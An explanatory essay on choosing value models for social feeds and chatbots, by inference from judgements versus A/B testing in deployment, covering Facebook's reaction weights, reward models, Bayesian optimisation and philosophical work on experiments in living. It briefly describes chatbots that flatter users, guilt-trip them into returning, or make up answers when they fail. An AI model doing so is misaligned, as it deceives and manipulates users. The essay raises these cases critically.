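# Choosing among candidate value models by trying their policies in deployment

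## Value models and the two ways to choose between them

A value model is a rule for scoring an AI system's possible outputs. A social media feed uses one to rank posts whenever someone opens the app. A chatbot's developer uses one during training to decide which answers the chatbot should learn to give. Different value models produce systems that behave differently, and developers often don't know which one they should use. They can try to choose by reasoning from people's judgements, past behaviour or written principles. Or they can build a version of the system from each value model, give the versions to real users and compare the results. Internet companies have long tested changes to their services the second way, and makers of language models now do too.

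### Scores and weights

Facebook's engineers use the term in a fairly narrow sense. Letham and Bakshy (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, describe the company's News Feed as a set of machine-learning models, each of which predicts one event, such as a click or a comment. A collection of weights and rules then combines the predictions into a single score for each post. That collection is the value model. Facebook (2021) published the core of the formula, which is a weighted sum:

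$$V = w_1Y_1 + w_2Y_2 + \dots + w_kY_k$$

Each $Y$ is the predicted probability that this viewer will take one kind of action on this post (like it, comment on it, share it), and each $w$ is the weight on that action. The feed sorts posts by $V$.

In Facebook's own example, a user named Juan is more likely to like a friend's running video but more likely to share an article about the Milky Way, and the ranking must put one of them first. The numerical example below uses some weights that the social network X disclosed in August 2026, but its probabilities are made up. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X gave 20 points for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like.

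| | Running video | Article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of a like | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Probability of a reply | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Probability of a copied link | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Score if a copied link weighs 20 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Score if a copied link weighs 10 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

With X's weights the article wins, because 0.5 × 0.06 + 5 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.012 comes to 0.32. Halve the weight on copied links and the video goes to the top, although Juan and the two posts are exactly as they were. (The order flips at a weight of 12.)

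The weights multiply predicted probabilities, so a rare action needs a large weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that walks through X's code, explains that this is why the weights can't be read as exchange rates, with one copied link equal to forty likes. In the table, the video gets more of its score from likes than from copied links, even though a copied link has forty times the weight. Real value models are also much more complicated than a three-term sum. X combines about sixty predictions and then adjusts the total, for instance by multiplying it by 0.75 for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow.

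A chatbot's value model consists of the rewards used to train it. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes several responses to a prompt, the training system rates them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, attributes a model's behaviour after training to "the set of reward signals, and their relative weighting". These signals often come from reward models, which are trained to predict how good a response is.

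In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe three chatbots trained at Meta that differed only in the weights given to three reward models. One reward model was for helpfulness, one was for safety, and one predicted whether a user would put a heart emoji (a "Love Reaction") on the response. All three chatbots had weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on Love was 0 in the first, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third.

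### From value model to policy

Users encounter the policy, which is what the system outputs in each situation. A candidate is a value model together with the policy built from it, so Meta had three candidates.

A feed computes its scores afresh as people use it, so an engineer who edits a weight changes what people see almost at once. A chatbot's reward weights affect it directly only during training. Trying another weight means training another model, which took Han and colleagues one to two days on 256 H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. The result also depends on the starting model, the prompts used in training and a penalty that keeps the new model from drifting too far from the old one. An engineer can predict something about what will rise and fall in a feed from two numbers in its formula, but very little about how a chatbot will talk from the difference between 0.1 and 0.3 on Love.

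### Why developers are unsure

Value uncertainty means not knowing which value model the system should follow, and it would exist even if every prediction were perfect. One reason is that users want different things. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) lets each person set weights between −1 and 1 on nineteen values, and describes two imaginary users, Jeanne and Jeff. The classifier gives a 6 to a post that strongly expresses "Caring". Jeanne's weight on that value is 1, so the post scores 6 and rises to the top of her feed. Jeff's weight is −1, so it scores −6 and sinks to the bottom of his. No single value model could suit them both. Personal weights avoid this problem, but they require finding out nineteen numbers about each user.

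The developer's own aims also conflict. OpenAI's list includes correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published principles and whether users like the answer. Meta's researchers found that the Love and safety rewards were negatively correlated, probably partly because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused them, even when it was right to refuse. Feeds have a similar problem. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, many of whom had found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to score worse on quality. Developers have to decide how much of one aim to give up for another, and they express that decision in the weights.

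A value model can also have unexpected consequences. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of an ordinary like. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) recount in *Choosing the Right Weights* that internal evidence linked the high weight on the angry reaction to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. Leaked documents also describe political parties in the EU complaining that a change to the algorithm had forced them to be more negative. An engineer looking at the formula might have predicted that angry posts would rise, but would have found it much harder to predict that parties would change what they wrote.

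### Choosing by inference

Inference means choosing a value model by reasoning from judgements, comparisons or principles, without deploying the candidates. The commonest method for chatbots is to show annotators two responses and ask which is better. The developer then fits a reward model $r$ so that differences in score match the choices. In the usual version, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is

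$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

so a lead of one point means that A should win about 73% of the time. Meta's helpfulness reward model came from comparisons of this kind. Notice how much they leave open, though. They tell the developer which answers annotators find helpful. They don't settle whether Love should weigh 0.1 or 0.3 beside helpfulness.

Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's goals from what they did and what else they could have done. For feeds, this means estimating how much users value a post from what they do with it, which is difficult because people click on plenty of things they don't value. Milli and colleagues handle this by giving each behaviour two properties. Its value-faithfulness is how much more likely a user is to do it with a post they would value on reflection than with one they would value less. Its variance is how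 noisy the platform's prediction of it is. If the people who post don't adapt to the weights, the best weight for users is proportional to value-faithfulness divided by variance. A behaviour with twice the value-faithfulness of another but four times the variance should therefore get half the weight. They applied the idea to a dataset of about 70 million web links shared on Facebook, and the resulting weights also reduced misinformation, even though their definition of user value did not account for it.

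A developer can also start from written principles, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Or it can ask people directly. Facebook surveys users on whether a post was worth their time and uses the answers to decide how much weight to give each prediction.

Using annotation and surveys to choose between candidates avoids exposing users to a bad one while the developer decides. Both methods cost money, but the bigger problem is that the developer could choose wrongly and not find out. Annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and Han and colleagues argue that their judgements may not match the priorities of everyday users. Survey answers are also hard to predict for people who weren't surveyed. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

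### Choosing by deployment

The alternative is to build each candidate, serve it to users and compare the outcomes. This measures how people react instead of relying on a series of assumptions about how they will. Letham and Bakshy consider this approach unavoidable for News Feed because the long-term outcomes they care about can be measured only on live users.

Trying policies in deployment has other drawbacks. Each candidate has to be built first, which takes few resources for a feed but considerable resources for a chatbot. A single test can also need millions of samples, because the effect of changing a weight is small compared with the ordinary variation in what people do. During the test, some users get a worse system than they would otherwise have had.

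In practice developers nearly always combine the two. Milli and colleagues report that employees usually set a feed's weights from A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* describes a model for Facebook's short videos that predicts survey answers and feeds its prediction into the "final value formula". This new term came from inference, and a live test can help to show how much weight it deserves. It is sensible to use inference to rule out candidates that no user should be exposed to, and deployment to choose among the acceptable ones when nobody can predict how people will respond.

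### What an A/B test is

The standard way to compare candidates is an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions of a system, called arms. Meta's test had three arms, one for each weight on Love, with at least a million prompts in each. Before the test starts, the developer picks an outcome metric for comparing the arms; Meta used the rate of Love Reactions. The developer usually also picks guardrail metrics, which must not get worse whatever happens to the outcome metric. Letham and Bakshy give the example of a team that wants to maximise "meaningful interactions" on News Feed subject to limits on other outcomes. The team would reject a candidate that produced the most interactions but broke a limit.

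Randomisation matters because people differ. Suppose a platform notices that users who see many heavily commented posts come back more often. Perhaps those posts draw them back. Or perhaps keen users have talkative friends, and would have come back anyway. Any comparison between two groups mixes these up:

$$\text{observed difference} = \text{effect of the version} + \text{difference that existed anyway}$$

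If a coin toss decides which version each user gets, keen users fall into both arms in about equal numbers, as do teenagers and people with traits that nobody recorded. The last term then averages zero, and its typical size shrinks as the arms grow. When the observed difference is too large for chance to explain, the version caused it. Data from ordinary use don't support that conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues note that weights estimated from such data are precise but biased by differences between users that are hard to remove credibly.

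The conclusion still applies only to these users, this metric and these weeks, with everyone outside the test on the old version. People who write posts, for example, have little reason to change what they write for a few test users.

The outcome metric also differs from the value model, though they are easy to confuse because both may involve clicks. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels of objective. A feed might rank posts by predicted clicks. The team might launch a new version because total clicks rose in a test of one or two weeks. Over the next six to twelve months, the company might judge the team by daily active users, compared with a group that never got the new features. The company as a whole might aim at revenue. The claim that a platform maximises clicks could therefore be true at one level and false at the other three.

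### The procedure in outline

Companies differ in the details, but a trial in deployment generally runs as follows.

1. The developer chooses the candidates and keeps the current version as a baseline. Feed engineers can afford many: Letham and Bakshy tested weight settings in batches of twenty. A chatbot developer may have two or three.
2. Offline checks weed out the bad ones. OpenAI runs its candidates through test questions and safety evaluations, and experienced staff spend time talking to them. Feed engineers can replay old sessions under the new weights and let their prediction models guess the reactions. At Facebook these simulations correlated with live results but exaggerated the effects, so they could not stand in for a live test.
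3. The system assigns users to arms at random, normally in shares that stay fixed throughout. Che, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization-Driven Adaptive Experimentation*, report that this is still the usual design, even though algorithms exist that move users towards the better arms as results arrive. Real results tend to come late and in a few large batches, and weekend users behave differently from Monday's.
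4. The developer measures the outcome and guardrail metrics. OpenAI looks at thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.
5. Someone decides. The numbers are one input among several, and they can win when they shouldn't, as when OpenAI released its April 2025 update on good test results despite its expert testers' doubts.
6. The winner goes out to everyone, or to nearly everyone if the company holds back a comparison group to see whether the gains last.

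The winner then becomes the baseline for the next round, and rounds can follow each other quickly. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on X's published code, lists five successive values since August 2026 for the weight on a predicted "not interested", from −43.2 to −55.72.

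## What observed outcomes can show about which values are right

Whether winning a trial in deployment shows that a value model is the right one depends on what the developer chose to measure.

### The outcome metric is also a value model

Suppose a developer has $K$ candidate value models, $w_1$ to $w_K$, and builds a policy $\pi_k$ from each. The developer deploys the policies, estimates the average of an outcome metric $Y$ under each one, and keeps the candidate with the highest average:

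$$k^* = \arg\max_k \; \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \pi_k]$$

The test measures averages of $Y$, but the developer has to choose $Y$. Because $Y$ scores some results higher than others, it is also a value model, one that scores the results of a whole policy instead of a single post or answer. In the News Feed example from Letham and Bakshy, the team chooses "meaningful interactions" before running any tests. If it had chosen time spent, a different policy might have won the same test on the same people. Guardrail metrics have the same problem, because someone has to pick them and set their limits.

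A developer who didn't know whether $w_1$ or $w_2$ was right therefore needs to know whether $Y$ is right. That can still be progress, since people who have no opinion on whether Love should weigh 0.1 or 0.3 may well agree on what they want a chatbot to do for its users. But another trial won't remove the remaining uncertainty, because the developer would need a further outcome to test $Y$ against, such as whether people are glad a year later that they used the product, and that outcome would then be the value model. Testing $Y$ against itself doesn't help either. Meta, for example, judged its three weights on Love by the rate of Love Reactions, so a win for the largest weight would show that the training worked, but not whether a chatbot should be trying to get Love Reactions.

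This way of choosing also suits some values better than others. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical treatment of AI systems that optimise an imperfect version of their designer's goals, calls a reward function "consequentialist" if it depends only on the outcome and not on the actions that produced it. Retention is consequentialist in this sense. If one chatbot brings back 48% of its users with good answers and another brings back 48% by making them feel guilty for leaving, they score the same. A developer who thinks the guilt-tripping is wrong in itself has to count it separately or forbid it in advance. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) uses the name "simple thesis" for the idea that engineers can solve the technical part of alignment first and add whatever values they like afterwards. Selection by outcomes is a reason to doubt this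 thesis, because it can account for values that aren't about results only after someone has turned them into a count or a rule.

### Agreed ends and disputed ends

If everyone agrees on the end and the candidates are only means to it, a trial shows which candidate works best, up to statistical noise. Suppose a company wants its coding assistant to write programs that pass their tests, and its engineers disagree about whether to reward short answers or long explanations during training. They can train both versions and count the passes. Robotics researchers do the same when they try several training rewards on a task whose goal nobody disputes. Many of the weights in a feed are also only means to an end. Letham and Bakshy mention that engineers include some terms in a value model only because they expect them to improve long-term outcomes that the model doesn't predict directly. An engineer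 who sees no value in comments themselves may still give them a high weight in the belief that they bring people back, and an experiment can show that this belief is wrong.

Now suppose the ends are in dispute. Policy A solves 62% of the tasks that users bring to it, and 48% of its users return. Policy B solves 66%, and 45% return. Let $v$ be the number of points of tasks solved that one point of return is worth. Then A is better if

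$$62 + 48v > 66 + 45v, \quad \text{that is, if } v > \tfrac{4}{3}$$

B scores higher at $v = 1$, by 111 to 110, but A scores higher at $v = 2$, by 158 to 156. Running the test on ten million more people would make the four percentages very precise but would give the developer no information about $v$.

The trial can still rule out some policies. If a policy C solved 61% and brought back 44%, A and B would each beat it on both counts, and the developer could drop C without knowing $v$, provided people agreed that more return is better, which not everyone would. People also sometimes disagree about $v$ because they disagree about facts. One manager might value return as a sign that users found the answers helpful, while another suspects that A's users come back because A didn't solve their problem the first time. The company can check whether they return with the same question. If they do,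 the first manager should stop counting those visits in A's favour. But if a third manager wants people to return because they see adverts when they do, the dispute is about whose interests count, and facts about why users return won't settle it.

The philosopher John Dewey thought that means and ends can't be neatly separated. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, someone walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to span it is narrow and she has bad balance, so the lake becomes less attractive to her. Learning about the means has changed her view of the end. Dewey held that the same is true of how much weight each value gets. A man who has always bought cheap, durable suits may decide that style matters more in a suit for job interviews, but he can't say how much more until he sees the suits. On this view, it is a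 mistake to ask the managers for $v$ before they have seen A and B.

This is a good reason to look at results before fixing the formula, but it doesn't justify the rule of taking the highest $Y$. In Dewey's examples, a person sees the consequences and then reconsiders what they want. A developer who ranks candidates by a fixed metric skips that reconsideration. Dewey also accepted that deliberation has to take some likings for granted at any given moment, even if people question them later.

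### When outcomes cannot separate the candidates

A trial can't distinguish between two candidates under any metric if their policies do the same thing in every case that comes up. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly, keeping to dirt paths where possible and avoiding grass. She never considers lava. On terrain without lava, a reward function that also penalised lava would send the robot along the same routes as the one she wrote, so she could watch it for a year without learning which of the two it had.

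A chatbot's equivalent of lava is a rare conversation. If some situation comes up once in a million prompts, an arm with a million prompts has about a 37% chance of never meeting it. If it does come up once, it makes almost no difference to the average. (Some value models never come apart at all, but those are harmless. Double every weight in a feed's weighted sum and every score doubles, so no post moves.)

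Two policies may behave differently in ways that the metrics leave out. Suppose two chatbots both solve 62% of tasks and both bring back 48% of users. When they can't do a task, the first says so and the second makes up an answer. The second chatbot's users don't find out until after the test. A larger sample won't distinguish the two, because neither metric measures whether a chatbot admits failure.

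Even when the candidates do produce different outcomes, it takes an extra assumption to get from the outcomes to a conclusion about values. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence $D$, makes this explicit:

$$P(w_k \text{ right} \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid w_k \text{ right})\; P(w_k \text{ right})}{\sum_j P(D \mid w_j \text{ right})\; P(w_j \text{ right})}$$

Suppose a developer tries a candid chatbot and an agreeable one, thinks each is equally likely to have the right values, and finds that the agreeable one retains more users. Users would have the same habits whichever values are right, so without some further assumption, this result is equally probable in either case. The developer should therefore still think each chatbot is 50% likely to have the right values.

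To learn anything from the trial, the developer has to assume some link between right values and what users do. Suppose the developer starts out 50% confident that the agreeable chatbot is the better one, and then users return to it more often. If the better chatbot wins this kind of comparison 70% of the time, the result should raise that confidence to 70%. If people like flattery so much that the better chatbot wins only 40% of the time, the same result should lower it to 40%. The developer can look for evidence about the link, for instance by checking whether users return more often to the chatbot that gives better answers on questions where the better answer is already known. But somebody had to judge which answers were better, using the kind of inference that the trial was supposed to replace.

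### Experiments in living

There is a serious case that people can't work out what is good without trying it. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued for "different experiments of living", so that the worth of different ways of life "should be proved practically, when any one thinks fit to try them". Dewey later treated a value judgement as a hypothesis of roughly the form "try it, you'll like it". He thought argument could make such a hypothesis plausible, but only acting on it could confirm it.

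Elizabeth Anderson's *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991) develops Mill's idea into an account of how experience can count as evidence about values. Her main example is Mill himself. His father raised him on the principles of Jeremy Bentham, who measured the good by quantities of pleasure. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once. He realised that he wouldn't, and fell into a long depression that Bentham's theory did nothing to relieve. *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser, 2024) quotes what Anderson calls the crucial test of a conception of the good, which is that it must be "personally compelling" to the person who lives by it and must explain both their crisis and their recovery.

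This supplies the kind of link that Bayes' rule requires. Someone lives by a set of values, things go well or badly, and that person judges whether the values make sense of what happened. Anderson also gives a historical case in which trial did better than argument. *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) examines how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried out systems of free labour after slavery. Freed people contested the terms and ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists, relying on moral argument, would have given them. Anderson's explanation is that experiments are more likely to correct moral biases when everyone affected can help design and interpret them.

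Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, also offers an answer to the regress of metrics. If every test of a value needs another value to judge the results, it seems impossible to show that a change is an improvement without assuming the conclusion. She proposes evaluating the process that caused the change. If people changed their norms because they learned something, that is a reason to think the new norms are better.

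Not much of this carries over to an A/B test in its usual form. A user sees one arm for a week or two and responds by clicking or coming back. Mill, by contrast, lived with Bentham's principles for years and reached a considered judgement on his own life. A retention metric would probably have counted him as satisfied for as long as he kept turning up to work. Users also have no part in choosing $Y$ or interpreting the results, and such participation was the condition that mattered in Anderson's history. If a policy changes what its users want, their responses are even harder to interpret.

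Mill thought people should experiment at their own risk and without injuring others. He argued that socialists deserved a chance to try out their schemes on a "moderate scale". Liberty Matters' *Mill and Experimentation* (2015) also attributes to him the condition that successful schemes should spread voluntarily, by example. An A/B test usually meets the condition about scale, but the company picks participants at random instead of asking for volunteers, and then switches everyone to the winning version. People can evidently still learn from an experiment they didn't choose, as Mill did from his father's. However, Mill could work out what was wrong with the theory and publish his objections, whereas retention data doesn't record users' reasons for staying or leaving.

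Schliesser's own subject, Robert Owen's factory village of New Lanark, is a closer match for product testing. Owen ran the village in the early nineteenth century, and he housed, schooled and drilled his workers there. He called it an experiment and declared its principles valid for all times and persons, but he never shared his data. The village was also immensely profitable for him.

A developer could get closer to what Mill had in mind by telling people how the versions differ, letting them choose one, and asking what they think of it after several months of use. The feed that lets each user set weights on nineteen values partly does this. But because people would choose their version instead of being assigned one at random, the developer could no longer be sure that the chatbots caused any difference in outcomes.

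### Inferring values from someone who already has them

In Mill's view, perhaps nobody knows what is good until someone has lived with it. Formal methods for inferring values generally assume instead that someone already knows, at least implicitly, and that the difficulty is conveying that knowledge to the machine.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot, often called an assistance game. Both receive the same payoff, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot keeps a probability distribution over the possible reward functions, updates it by watching the human, and uses it to choose its actions.

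In one of their examples, the human values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1 - \theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two items. Then the robot can make either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. A human working alone would make two paperclips. If the human does that here, and the robot started out treating all values of $\theta$ as equally likely, the robot would conclude that $\theta$ is above 0.5, with an average of 0.75. It would then make 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to the human, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. The human does better to make one of each, provided the robot takes this as a sign of near-indifference, because the human then loses 0.04 on the first move and gains 3.2 on the second.

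Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that behaving as an expert would in isolation is not, in general, the best way to teach the robot. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a much faster way to solve these games, without assuming that the human is rational. The human also teaches in its solutions. Making two paperclips is therefore different evidence about a person's values if they are teaching than if they are just making paperclips. A click in an A/B test is still harder to interpret, because the person who clicked may not have been thinking about what they value.

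Inverse reward design starts from something the designer has already written. Alice's reward function counts as evidence of what she wants, on the assumption that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the settings they have in mind:

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ is the set of weights Alice wrote, $w^*$ is the set she would have written if she had thought of everything, and $\tilde{M}$ is the terrain she had in mind. The features $\phi(\xi)$ describe a route $\xi$, for example by how much grass it crosses, and the average is over the routes the robot takes when it follows $\tilde{w}$. A larger $\beta$ means more trust in Alice's skill. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$. Since the terrain had no lava, rewards that penalise lava and rewards that ignore it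 fit the evidence equally well. The robot can't tell which she meant, so it chooses a cautious route. In a simulated grid world, a robot that followed $\tilde{w}$ literally drove through the lava, and one that used inverse reward design went round it.

The assistance game lets the robot keep learning as it acts. Inverse reward design has only the formula and the setting, and it mainly shows the robot where not to trust the formula. A developer could treat the winner of an A/B test the same way, as good evidence about the situations in the test and very little evidence about any others. But neither method is much help to a developer who doesn't know, even implicitly, what to want. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up in which the robot can ask the designer questions, states as an assumption that the designer implicitly knows the true reward.

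### Measuring outcomes and asking what they are worth

In the example of policies A and B, the developer could measure the percentages but not $v$. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022), in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, split the problem in the same place. They look for the design $x$ that solves

$$\max_x \; g(f(x))$$

For a feed, $x$ would be a setting of the weights. The function $f$ turns that setting into a list of outcomes, such as 62% solved and 48% returning, and $g$ assigns the list a value. The developer learns $f$ from experiments and $g$ from a decision-maker, who compares two lists at a time and picks the better one. Lin and colleagues ask for comparisons because decision-makers often can't state a trade-off directly.

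If a manager prefers B's results to A's, for example, $v$ must be below 4/3. Next the manager compares A with an imaginary policy that solves 64% and brings back 45%. If A wins this time, $v$ must be above 2/3. Two answers have narrowed it down to a fairly small range. The actual method is more flexible. It allows for occasional mistakes in the answers, and it doesn't assume that every point of return is worth the same amount, or even that more is always better. (A doctor wants the concentration of a drug in the blood to be near a target, not as high as possible.)

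The work alternates between two stages. The developer runs a batch of A/B tests and fits a statistical model that predicts the outcomes of untested settings. Then the decision-maker answers a series of comparisons, which can include hypothetical results, so this stage needn't wait for more tests. The algorithm focuses on results that the system could plausibly achieve, since comparisons involving a chatbot that solves 99% of tasks would waste time if no setting comes close. The answers determine which settings to test in the next batch. At the end, the decision-maker looks at all the measured results and chooses one, which lets them reconsider, as Dewey wanted.

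In simulations, including a vehicle design problem, this method found better designs than the alternatives, among them methods that try to map out every possible trade-off before anyone says which ones matter. Those results are evidence that the algorithm finds what the decision-maker prefers, but not that the decision-maker prefers the right things. In Lin and colleagues' example of internet experiments, a data scientist makes the comparisons. Anderson's condition would have the users make them, or at least take part, but users would disagree with each other, and the method learns a single $g$. The decision-maker can also weigh only the listed outcomes, so a manager comparing 62% and 48% with 66% and 45% has no way to object that one of the chatbots makes things up.

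## Tuning the weights of social media feeds by experiment

Social media feeds have the longest record of value models chosen by experiment. Facebook's engineers described their method in papers from 2017 and 2019, and leaked documents show some effects of the company's weights. Outside researchers have since tested rankings that the platforms didn't offer.

### Why the tests need live users

The News Feed value model contains more than one weight per predicted action. Some terms depend on features of the post, such as how closely the viewer is connected to its author, and some rules apply an extra weight only under certain conditions. Letham and Bakshy tuned 10 to 20 of these numbers at a time. Testing every combination would be impractical because ten weights with three possible values each give 59,049 settings, and each A/B test uses up a share of the available users.

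Replaying old sessions can't replace live tests, for two reasons. The models that predict clicks and comments were trained on what people did under the current weights, so they become less reliable as the new weights move further from the current ones. The replay also leaves out the limits on people's time and the way their use of the feed today affects whether and how they use it tomorrow. If a setting fills the feed with long videos, for example, viewers get through fewer posts. A simulator that adds up predicted comments on fifty posts will overestimate the total if the viewer would have stopped at thirty.

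### Choosing which weights to try next

Bayesian optimisation searches a large space with few tests. The engineers test a spread of settings, fit a statistical model to the results, use the model to pick the next settings, and repeat. The usual model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings produce similar outcomes. For any untested setting $x$, it gives a predicted outcome and a margin of uncertainty that grows with distance from the tested settings.

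A formula called expected improvement then scores each untested setting. If $f(x)$ is the outcome under $x$ and $f^*$ is the best outcome so far, the score is

$$EI(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; f(x) - f^*)\right]$$

Suppose the best setting so far raised meaningful interactions by 1%. The model predicts a rise of 1% for setting A, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a rise of 0.8% for setting B, with a standard deviation of 1. A scores 0.08 and B scores 0.31, so the algorithm tests B, even though A has the better prediction. B might turn out to be excellent, and if it turns out badly the formula counts that as zero. (The people who get B during the test may see it differently.)

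Each setting's score is multiplied by the probability that the setting stays within every guardrail limit. If that probability is 90% for A but only 20% for B, the scores become 0.07 and 0.06, so A goes first.

*Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (Letham, Karrer and colleagues, 2017) addresses a problem this leaves open. In tests of ranking systems, the measurement error is about as large as the effects, so nobody knows $f^*$ or which of the tested settings really stayed within the limits. The method draws many sets of true values that could plausibly have produced the noisy results, computes the expected improvement under each set, and averages. On four artificial problems, it found better settings than methods that replace $f^*$ with a single best guess.

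Letham and colleagues also tried the algorithm on a live ranking system at Facebook, tuning six parameters of the component that gathers posts for the ranking model. There was a strong trade-off between the metric they wanted to raise and the one they had to protect. After a first batch of 31 settings, the algorithm proposed three more, and one of those beat the existing system and all 31 earlier settings while keeping the protected metric within its limit. Letham and colleagues say that teams often prefer to choose the final setting by hand, because the choice has lasting effects and they want to weigh the trade-offs themselves.

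### Combining a few live tests with a biased simulator

Twenty live tests are too few to model ten or more weights. Across 11 experiments with nine outcomes each, Letham and Bakshy found that a model fitted to twenty live results usually predicted little better than guessing the average every time. Their solution was to add 100 simulated results, bias included, and let the model learn the bias:

$$f_{\text{live}}(x) = f_{\text{sim}}(x) + \text{bias}(x)$$

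This works if the bias changes smoothly with the weights, since a few live tests are then enough to estimate it for any weights. The model made useful predictions for most of the 99 outcomes when the simulated results were included.

How much a simulation is worth depends on $\rho$, the correlation between simulated and live outcomes. If $\epsilon(n)$ is the prediction error after $n$ live tests alone, then the error after $n$ live tests and $m$ simulations is at least

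$$\rho^2\,\epsilon(n+m) + (1-\rho^2)\,\epsilon(n)$$

and usually not far above it. At $\rho^2 = 1$ a simulation is as good as a live test, and at zero it is worthless. For one outcome with a high correlation, 2 live tests and 90 simulations gave better predictions than 18 live tests. For another, with $\rho^2$ at 0.09, the simulator didn't help at all until there were at least five live results.

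The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Test 20 settings on live users and 100 in the simulator.
2. Fit the joint model and use expected improvement to propose 30 new settings.
3. Run those 30 in the simulator and refit the model.
4. Test the most promising 8 to 10 on live users, then go back to step 2.

The third step reduces the number of tests and protects users, because it removes many risky settings like B before anyone is exposed to them.

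In one experiment, Letham and Bakshy tuned 13 weights subject to three limits. Most of the first 20 settings tested live broke a limit, and none of the rest beat the existing weights, which engineers had tuned by hand. Two more rounds found significantly better settings, after 40 live tests and 160 simulations in total. Four other experiments, with 10 to 20 weights, also succeeded with 40 to 50 live tests each. These results are good evidence that the search works, but much weaker evidence about whether the feed improved, because Letham and Bakshy describe what they were maximising only as "a particular objective outcome".

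### Comments, emoji and the angry reaction

Leaked documents give a better idea of how Facebook's choices affected its users. The events below are historical, and the weights may have changed since.

In December 2017 Facebook was looking for a way to fix a problem with engagement, according to internal documents described by the television station KEYT. It chose a new metric, "meaningful social interactions", which gave points for likes, comments and replies to event invitations. The points depended partly on how the people involved were related. The new ranking launched in early 2018 and quickly helped engagement, according to an internal note from November 2019.

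It also changed which posts did well. The Wall Street Journal (2021) describes an email in which Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the change. A BuzzFeed post on things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its self-care articles and animal stories were struggling. Under a metric based on comments, posts that start arguments score well unless something else in the formula counts against them. But Peretti's email is one publisher's complaint, and BuzzFeed's business depended on going viral on Facebook. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports that Facebook defended the 2018 change and blamed partisan divisions on history.

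The emoji reactions are a cleaner case, because the weights are known. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported from the documents that Facebook began counting each reaction as five likes in 2017, on the theory that posts with many reactions kept people engaged. A staff member warned that favouring posts that make users angry could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that such posts were linked to misinformation and toxicity. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* adds that, at the last moment that year, Facebook dropped a proposal to lower the weights, then cut them to one and a half likes in 2020. It eventually set the weight on the angry reaction to zero.

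After Facebook removed the weight on anger, its data scientists found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, according to Nieman Lab (2021). Engagement didn't change, according to *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blog summary of Merrill and Oremus's report. If so, the weight wasn't increasing engagement, which was Facebook's justification for it.

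Some commentators thought the press had made too much of this. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that engineers had to give the new buttons some weight, and that a reaction plausibly signals more feeling than a like. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love did far more to promote posts overall. That is true of the total, but a feed ranks posts against each other. Under the old weight, a 5% chance of an angry reaction helped a post as much as an extra 25% chance of a like, however rare anger was elsewhere.

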